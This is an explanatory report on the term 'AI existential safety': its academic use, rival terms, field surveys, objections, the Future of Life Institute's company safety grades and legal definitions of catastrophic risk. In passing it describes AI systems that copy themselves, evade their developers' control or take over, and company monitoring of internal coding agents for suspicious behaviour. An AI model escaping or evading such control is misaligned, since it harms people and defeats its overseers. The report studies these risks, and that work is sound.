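Sixty-four professors have put their names on a public page about "AI existential safety", but their entries don't show which terms they use in their papers. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers use "existential safety" compared with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "existential risk". The evidence is limited to scattered papers that use the phrase, some studies of related vocabulary, and a few researchers' explanations of their own word choices. It suggests that academics rarely adopted the phrase, although many share the concern behind it and some draw Critch's distinctions in other terms.

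### Papers that use the phrase

Academics were using "alignment" before "AI existential safety". A few months before ARCHES appeared, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015 and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic.

Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in their title and abstract, and a 2023 book chapter put it in a subtitle. Later uses are more incidental. Field (2025) wrote about "the discourse on AI existential safety" but titled the paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the phrase from the Future of Life Institute, whose grades for AI companies it reports.

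*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, has a category called "Catastrophic and Existential AI Safety". The category covers seven dangers, including self-replication, autonomous weapons and the loss of human agency, and a model scores worse if it is more likely to give unsafe responses. The benchmark defines existential risk in terms of irreversible, high-impact outcomes that can spread through a system, which could include far more than extinction. Because it scores models individually, it reveals little about the danger that most worried Critch, harm from many systems that each behave acceptably.

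These examples show that the phrase was still in use in 2026, but not how common it was. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used surveys of the field to compile 114 keywords for finding safety papers, which two graduate researchers then reviewed. The published list includes "existential risk", "AI safety", "AI alignment research", and even "multipolar dynamics" and "race to the bottom", which were central to Critch's argument, but not "existential safety". This is weak evidence that the phrase was uncommon, because a paper that used it would probably match some other keyword, although a literal search for "AI safety" would miss "AI existential safety".

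Institutions have used the phrase more prominently than papers have, chiefly through the Future of Life Institute's fellowships and directory.

### A history written under the new name

The fullest academic treatment is a chapter by Burden and colleagues, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety* (Open Book Publishers, 2023). The chapter takes its definition of AI existential safety from Critch's November 2020 post and its idea of alignment, a separate concept, from ARCHES, also by Critch.

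They applied the newer name to people who had worked long before it existed. Their history starts with early speculation, such as I. J. Good's idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs even better machines. It then covers the more formal work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s, and the research that followed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning. Alignment is the main subject of this history, since most of these people were trying to understand it.

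As the history goes on, the distinction fades. Burden and colleagues described four research directions that they hoped would represent the field:

- Iterated amplification breaks a task into parts small enough for people to check, and trains AI systems on those parts.
- Debate has two language models argue about a question so that a person can judge an answer too difficult to check directly.
- Interpretability looks inside neural networks for recognisable parts, such as detectors for curves or dogs' heads.
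- Embedded agency is a mathematical theory of how an AI system relates to the world it is part of.

All four are alignment research on most definitions, and none is about several people sharing control of an AI system. The chapter's four detailed scenarios of catastrophe are also alignment failures. In one of them, competition leads a company to skimp on "existential safety/alignment", seemingly treating the two terms as synonyms. A footnote cites Critch's stories of multipolar failure among scenarios in which "misaligned AI" ends badly. That reading has some basis, since the companies in the Production Web did turn out to have the wrong objectives, but Critch had told the stories to draw attention to problems other than misalignment.

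Burden and colleagues recognised other dangers, such as the misuse of AI, a higher risk of nuclear war from new sensors and cyberweapons, and a decline in humanity's ability to deliberate. They also welcomed the arrival of social scientists through AI governance. But these topics get only a short passage in a chapter mostly about alignment. As a history, the chapter may simply reflect what people had worked on. If so, it documents the imbalance that Critch complained about.

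They concluded that a "formalised academic discipline" had formed, but that only hundreds of people worked in it. For a discipline, it depended heavily on informal writing, and even the definition of its name came from a forum post.

### Rival terms

Academics have several other names for the same danger, the closest being "existential risk", or "x-risk". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used it roughly in Bostrom's sense. Like Critch and Krueger, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for AI researchers, but they borrowed much of their vocabulary from safety engineering. They treated risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. For example, a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building further from a town or giving its workers protective clothing.

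They then divided AI safety research into four areas. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. Systemic safety deals with the system's surroundings, such as malicious users and institutions that reason badly. Alignment is therefore only part of reducing existential risk. This is the distinction Critch wanted, though they didn't use his term for it.

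Hendrycks and Mazeika also measured reliability in "nines". If something succeeds with probability $p$, it has $k$ nines, where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. In Critch's example of a million operations, each operation would need about 6.2. Engineers can often stop once a system is reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that this doesn't apply to existential risks, because people can't tolerate even one failure. If catastrophes arrived at random, each extra nine would make civilisation last ten times longer on average. They also designed "X-Risk Sheets", which help researchers analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk. Critch and Krueger had attached warnings to other people's research directions, whereas the sheets ask researchers to examine their own.

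*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish ordinary safety from existential safety, though it doesn't use the phrase "existential safety". The researchers fine-tuned language models on one of three "constitutions", which are written descriptions of how a model should think and behave. These described a virtuous agent, an agent subordinate to human authority, and a generic helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers tested the models for everyday problems such as misinformation and illegal advice, and for whether they would endorse or adopt behaviour that would endanger humanity if a super-powerful AI did the same. The results suggest that training a model to be subordinate reduces the existential risk but makes it easier for users to talk the model into ordinary misbehaviour. This trade-off would be hard to describe if "safety"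 meant both things, though nobody knows how well such tests predict what a much more powerful system would do.

Other writers name the outcome more plainly. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement calling "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the same word, although its list of dangers includes permanent authoritarian rule, which people could survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "catastrophic", which leaves open whether anyone survives. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), keeps "AI existential risk" in its subtitle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its title from popular slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and reports experts' guesses from 0% to almost 100%.

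Engineers have an alternative term, "loss of control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on methods for analysing hazards in complex systems. It cites similar work by Simon Mylius, who is listed in the Future of Life Institute's directory but titled his paper *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Researchers can evidently join a community for AI existential safety without using the phrase in their titles. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead keeps the older term "AI safety" and broadens it to cover everything from immediate failures to potential existential dangers.

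There is little need for the term "existential safety", because people who mean extinction, as ARCHES did, can say "extinction", and those who mean Bostrom's broader idea can say "existential risk", which came into use eighteen years earlier. Unlike those terms, though, "existential safety" names a goal instead of a danger. It would be odd to say that an economist works on existential safety if she studies existential risk without trying to reduce it.

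### Who works in the field and which terms they know

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people around AI safety as a community with its own way of producing knowledge. They traced three ideas that hold it together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They also identified four ways such ideas develop and spread: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Only research papers are a standard academic channel, so a count of papers would miss much of how the vocabulary spreads.

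Existential risk is a small part of the peer-reviewed research surveyed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383 after screening, and sorted these by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a classifier unreliable. Papers that directly discuss existential risk fell into the smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior".

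Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than preventing an existential catastrophe. That is surely right, but their method exaggerates the contrast. Their search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning, but not "existential". They acknowledged that they left out forums and most preprints (ARCHES is itself a preprint) and stopped searching in November 2023. Their results are best read as a survey of what journals and conferences had accepted by then.

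Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences up to 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and called the division a schism.

Some of their other figures suggest a less stark divide. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords. When one researcher worked on safety and the other on ethics, 16.9% of pairs were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors. That was more than the 15.0% for two ethics researchers, but less than the 21.5% expected by chance. Still, fewer than one paper in ten combined the subjects. This matters for existential safety because Critch expected research on fairness and accountability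 to help with it.

Field asked researchers directly. Of 1,090 people who received the survey, most of them authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, 111 replied. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. Another question asked how well they knew certain terms:

| Term | All respondents who knew at least a little about it | Academics who did |
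|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 57% | 74% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning, while "instrumental convergence" and "coherent extrapolated volition" are standard in discussions of existential risk. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Most of the academics barely knew these two terms.

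Field didn't ask about "existential safety", and an expert could guess its meaning more easily than that of "instrumental convergence". The sample is also small, and people who answer a survey about AI safety may be unusually interested in it. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the terms, which Field took as a reason to explain the concepts better. But their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

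### Four ways to damage the discussion

Critch and Krueger expected the subject to be difficult to talk about. ARCHES lists damage to the discussion (type 2d) among the social conditions that make extinction more likely, because people who can't discuss a danger openly can't assess it together. It names alarmism, politicisation, concerns about dangerous information, and association with science fiction, each of which gives academics a reason to avoid the term.

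Critch and Krueger noted that if researchers raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, others stop listening. They also noted the opposite problem, citing an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote for an academic audience in 2021, was similarly cautious. It referred to "long-term and long-tail risks" instead of discussing existential risk in full. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a colleague explained that many academic readers would have been unwilling to hear that discussion, and presented many of the same research areas again with existential risk as the explicit motive. This is the best direct evidence that AI researchers softened their words for academic readers, though it shows only how the writers expected those readers to react.

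Critch and Krueger also saw climate change as a warning about politics. Beliefs about it correlate strongly with party affiliation, and they feared the same for existential safety. By 2025, Field thought the online debate had begun to turn "tribal", with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist". The division among academics has less to do with parties than with movements. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observed that people associate existential risk with effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, and that this worries researchers who work on safe AI but don't share those views. Critch had wanted a term that people could use without joining any movement, but "existential" was already associated with Bostrom, so the term may have kept its link to those movements.

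Researchers might stop sharing ideas about existential safety for fear that the information would help someone do harm. This would be a serious obstacle in a university, where careers depend on publishing, but there is little sign that it has put academics off. The field's distance from academia may have mattered more. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and so lost academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Even when a discussion takes place on a public forum, professors who don't follow the forum will miss almost all of it.

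The most persistent association has been with science fiction. Critch and Krueger wrote in their preface that sensational media reports deterred some academics, and quoted the astronomer Martin Rees on how Hollywood disasters make real ones harder to take seriously. Rees also had doubts about some of the people who issued warnings. Burden and colleagues recount that he compared belief in a coming "singularity", a point at which technology advances incomprehensibly fast, to belief in the Rapture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) still included a section on the objection that extinction scenarios are science fiction, even though AI had already solved famous open problems in mathematics.

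All of these problems affect "existential risk" at least as much as "existential safety", so they can't explain why academics preferred the older phrase. They may explain why some avoided both and wrote about robustness or "long-tail risks" instead.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger suggested checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their views honestly, and whether the public and the experts agree about the risks. They offered no technical remedy. Field's survey gives some evidence of expert opinion, but researchers who strongly agree with a statement on an anonymous form might still not say so in a grant application.

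### Objections to the existential framing

Some academics reject the framing because they think it does harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to also resist safety measures. They added that they didn't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

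Critch would have agreed with much of this, since he wanted a separate name partly to keep "AI safety" broad. With two terms, someone who thinks the extinction scenarios are nonsense can still support AI safety. The objection therefore counts against using "safety" as a euphemism, and somewhat in favour of "existential safety".

Critics of the framing also argue, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that attention to unlikely but enormous risks takes money and talent away from addressing harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised people. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* similarly describes existential risks as inherent in how people conceptualise AI, and separate from how they interact with actual models.

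The extent of the distraction is hard to establish. Safety and ethics had almost equal numbers of papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample, so neither had crowded the other out of those conferences. But the counts don't show what researchers would have done otherwise, and many of the safety papers had nothing to do with extinction. Critch and Krueger wrote that they had left out other social issues only to keep ARCHES focused, and that the omission was not a judgement of their importance. They saw the overlap with present-day safety and ethics as an opportunity for collaboration.

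The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini raise a more fundamental objection. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. They oppose any separate discipline for existential risks from AI, "regardless of what label" it has, so changing the name from "AI safety" to "AI existential safety" would not satisfy them.

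One of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reasons is that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, and researchers who assign these to different fields may overlook the connection. Another reason is that creating a separate field gives its projects priority before anyone has compared them with the alternatives. Two papers could report similar experiments, but only the one that made a claim about future systems would count as part of the field, and the people most likely to make such claims already believe in the field's premises. The invented applicant Chloe faced the same problem under the Future of Life Institute's definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

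They consider the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer in a single, broad field, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't.

That reply assumes that people can compare the merits fairly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A field that rewards measurable results may therefore neglect a danger that hasn't arrived yet, even if that danger is greater. For most harms, researchers could correct this after the first accident, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards.

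Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also stronger against a separate discipline than against a separate term. They want research on social harms and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers could still say which of their projects were meant to prevent extinction if both changes happened, just as cardiologists and dermatologists train at the same medical schools and still name the organs they treat.

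## Existential safety in company grades, and the words used in law

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also uses "existential safety" to describe how well a company has prepared for AI that could match or surpass human abilities. Outside experts grade AI companies on this and other aspects of safety in FLI's AI Safety Index, which it has published since December 2024. Critch and Krueger had used the term for a goal that researchers anywhere could work towards. A company can help with that goal by publishing useful research and still be badly prepared for the AI it is building.

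### How the index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and FLI averaged the grades. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

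This arrangement matches Critch's vocabulary, whether or not FLI had it in mind. "AI safety" is the broad heading and existential safety is one part of it, while chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide come under current harms. The six domains have equal weight in the overall grade, so a company with an F (0 points) in existential safety and an A+ (4.3 points) in the other five would average $21.5/6$, or about 3.6, a B+.

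The existential safety domain has four indicators:

- Existential safety strategy: has the company published a concrete plan for managing catastrophic risks from AI as capable as humans or more so? FLI looks for a technical plan to keep such AI aligned and under control, criteria for halting development, defences against hackers backed by states, and a way to stop insiders from using the AI to seize political power.
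- Internal monitoring and control interventions: does the company watch for dangerous behaviour in the AI systems that its own staff use? It has to tie particular measures to particular levels of capability. General promises don't count, nor does research that it has no stated plan to apply.
- Technical AI safety research: how much has the company published that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm? Interpretability counts, but papers on hallucinations or on making AI more capable do not.
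- Supporting external safety research: does the company mentor outside researchers, fund them or give them special access to its models?

FLI found no explicit strategy at any of the nine companies for keeping human-level AI under control, and no published numerical limit on the risk of losing control. The companies differed more on the other indicators. OpenAI uses one of its strongest models to read the full record of what its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning, and to alert staff to anything suspicious. FLI found no public monitoring plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46 relevant pieces of research, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, while the other four published none. These counts are a measure of effort rather than value, since a major discovery counts the same as a minor one.

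The domain covers more than extinction. FLI also wants companies to explain how they would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. But none of the indicators measures whether several companies' products would be dangerous together. One reviewer did object to relying mainly on alignment, arguing that in cases of suicide and cyberattacks the systems had arguably been aligned "too well" with their users. Critch had made a similar argument about AI and human survival.

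### The grades since 2024

FLI called the domain "Existential Safety Strategy" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). It switched to "Existential Safety" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and kept that name in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition. These are the grades in the four documents, with a dash where FLI did not assess the company:

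| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The best grade any company has received for existential safety is a D+. News outlets correctly reported that no company scored above a D in either 2025 edition, but this does not hold for the other two editions. In its 2026 text, FLI states that no company exceeded a C-, which is true but suggests a higher top grade than its table shows.

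Small changes in these grades may mean very little. FLI seems to round down, since xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F although it was closer to a D-, which is worth 0.7. If FLI rounds domain grades the same way, a company that three reviewers graded D, D and F would average 0.67 and receive an F. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined between December 2025 and July 2026, which alone could move a company from D to D+.

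Anthropic and OpenAI both rose to D+ in 2026 even though the reviewers thought companies were becoming less committed to stopping development. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, it promised only to delay development as needed while it believed it had a significant lead. Google DeepMind changed its policy from "would" put development on hold to "may", and then dropped the commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for its most dangerous category of model.

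Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what several developers do, and that stopping alone could be counterproductive. This is the same problem as that of the 100 companies. The reviewers replied that attaching such conditions to stopping encourages a race to the bottom. Both points can be correct, and grading individual companies can't settle how they should act as a group.

The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. They still had "no explicit safety strategy". A company can therefore get a D+ without having even part of a plan, although FLI's grading scale describes a D as a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans.

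### How much a low grade reveals

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Z.ai told FLI that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not made it public, and it received an F. FLI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. So an F is good evidence that outsiders have no credible plan to examine, but weaker evidence that the company has none. A company could also earn a better grade than it deserves by describing precautions it doesn't follow.

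The standard may also be higher than anyone can currently meet. For an A, a company needs a strategy with "quantitative safeguards". In comments accompanying the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Stuart Russell said that nothing companies were doing provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that the present approach to AI might never support one. A year later, according to Cumming's report for FLI, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), he asked for proof that companies could keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, or eight nines in Hendrycks and Mazeika's measure. The low grades therefore partly reflect the state of the science, not just the companies' negligence. In its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), FLI responded that a company without a credible plan could instead make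 clear that it doesn't intend to build such AI.

The grades also don't rank companies by how dangerous they are. FLI's 2026 grading sheet describes Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, yet Anthropic shares the best grade. DeepSeek got an F although it had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose the companies. A company that builds weaker AI and ignores existential safety may do less to endanger humanity than one that builds the strongest AI and publishes 46 safety papers. The grades don't estimate the probability of extinction either.

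FLI describes the reviewers as independent, and chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But four of them have served on every panel, including Russell and Krueger, who had both warned about extinction long before the index existed. In 2024 Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predicted AI could end humanity had no strategy to prevent this. A reviewer who thought superintelligence was decades away might accept every fact in the grading sheets and still see no reason to fail a company for lacking a plan. The first panel did include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the survey that warned against treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk.

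FLI campaigns for regulation. Cumming's press release included both the December 2025 grades and a complaint from FLI's president, Max Tegmark, that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. FLI also discourages its research fellows from joining five of the companies in the index. Its goals enter the index directly. Under information sharing, one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence, for which FLI had gathered signatures, and another records whether the company answered FLI's survey. Both can affect the overall grade, though neither belongs to the existential safety domain.

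This is a reason to check the grades, which readers can do because FLI publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers. Someone who distrusts the panel can still look up whether Google DeepMind dropped its commitment to pause. The facts about companies' policies are more useful than the letter grades, which also depend on how seven reviewers weighed those facts.

### How companies responded

Mistral, which came last overall in 2026, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that risk.

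Outside researchers can study an open model more freely, and FLI's grading sheet gives Mistral credit for this under support for external research. But customers who choose their own controls can also remove them, and Mistral can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The reply also doesn't answer the reviewers' main criticism, that Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of advanced AI and have described no plan for controlling it.

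Other companies have responded mainly by answering the index's survey or declining to. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. Meta had ignored the previous one, while xAI had answered that one but not the 2026 survey. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies and that their participation "shows that they care". He has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey is much easier than writing a plan. Z.ai's chief executive also signed the statement against superintelligence, according to Cumming, but the company got an F for existential safety a few weeks later.

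### How news reports described the term

Journalists often replaced "existential safety" with more familiar words. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) used "existential risk planning", which is close to what FLI meant. Its opening sentence says companies lack guardrails against "catastrophic misuse or loss of control", which explains the danger without mentioning extinction.

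Reporting on the same edition, The Independent wrote that no company scored above a D "when evaluated for existential risk". A reader could take this to mean that experts had measured how likely each company was to destroy humanity. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* instead referred to "preparations for severe AI failures". This makes clear that the grade is for preparation, but a severe failure could be much smaller than an existential one. eWeek also warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

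The loosest use of the term was in the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) on Fortune's website, which said that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on "an existential safety index". All three had earned an F for existential safety but a D overall. The headline gave the whole index the name of one domain, which blurs existential safety with "AI safety", as Critch had feared. The article itself accurately explained that the domain concerns companies chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

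FLI's 2026 report also varies the wording, listing the domain as "Existential Risk Strategy" in one place and "Existential Safety Strategy" in another. The two names mean the same thing, because a strategy for existential risk is also a strategy for existential safety. Without the word "strategy", they would differ, because a high grade for "existential risk" sounds like a high level of risk.

### The words lawmakers chose

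FLI noted in its 2026 report that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address strategies for existential risk. It emphasised these strategies in the index because it considered planning for such risk a pressing need. The main laws on advanced AI instead use terms that cover far smaller harms.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". Unlike "existential", the word "systemic" describes how harm spreads, not how bad the result is. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm that can spread at scale and affects public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

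Systemic risk therefore includes discrimination, disinformation and invasions of privacy, none of which has to threaten anyone's life. The Act's introductory text also mentions AI models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", so lawmakers had heard some of the concerns behind existential safety. But the text doesn't mention extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. Extinction would presumably count as a harm to society as a whole, but a company could read this passage without considering extinction.

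California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" and gives it a number. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
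- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody could meet California's definition, and so could a poison gas attack that killed 60 people. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the threshold of 50, so "catastrophic" covers a wide range of disasters that "existential" leaves out. The low threshold is practical because officials can check whether 50 people died and still enforce the law afterward, which would be impossible after extinction.

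SB 53 also leaves out some dangers that Critch considered existential. It would cover an AI system that escaped its developer and quickly killed everyone. It might not cover the Production Web, because its companies use up the air and water over many years and no single incident causes the deaths. It also might not cover a permanent dictatorship that came about without mass casualties or property damage. The European definition doesn't require a single incident, so it could more easily cover a gradual disaster, provided the harm came from the special capabilities of very advanced models.

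Other American states have used similar language. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, referred to "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute listed in July 2026 among state laws in force or due to take effect, uses "catastrophic risk". Like California's law, it protects employees who tell the authorities that a developer's activities pose a serious danger to the public because of such a risk. Employees can use this protection without having to show that humanity itself is in danger.

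The official wording closest to "existential safety" is in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, which calls for preventing any loss of control that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity". In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger wanted to protect humanity's survival. Adding "development" brings the framework's wording closer to Bostrom's concern with humanity's potential. The framework is policy guidance and creates no direct legal obligations. FLI gave it to the reviewers as background for grading the three Chinese companies. The reviewers failed all three on existential safety and described leaving the matter entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".
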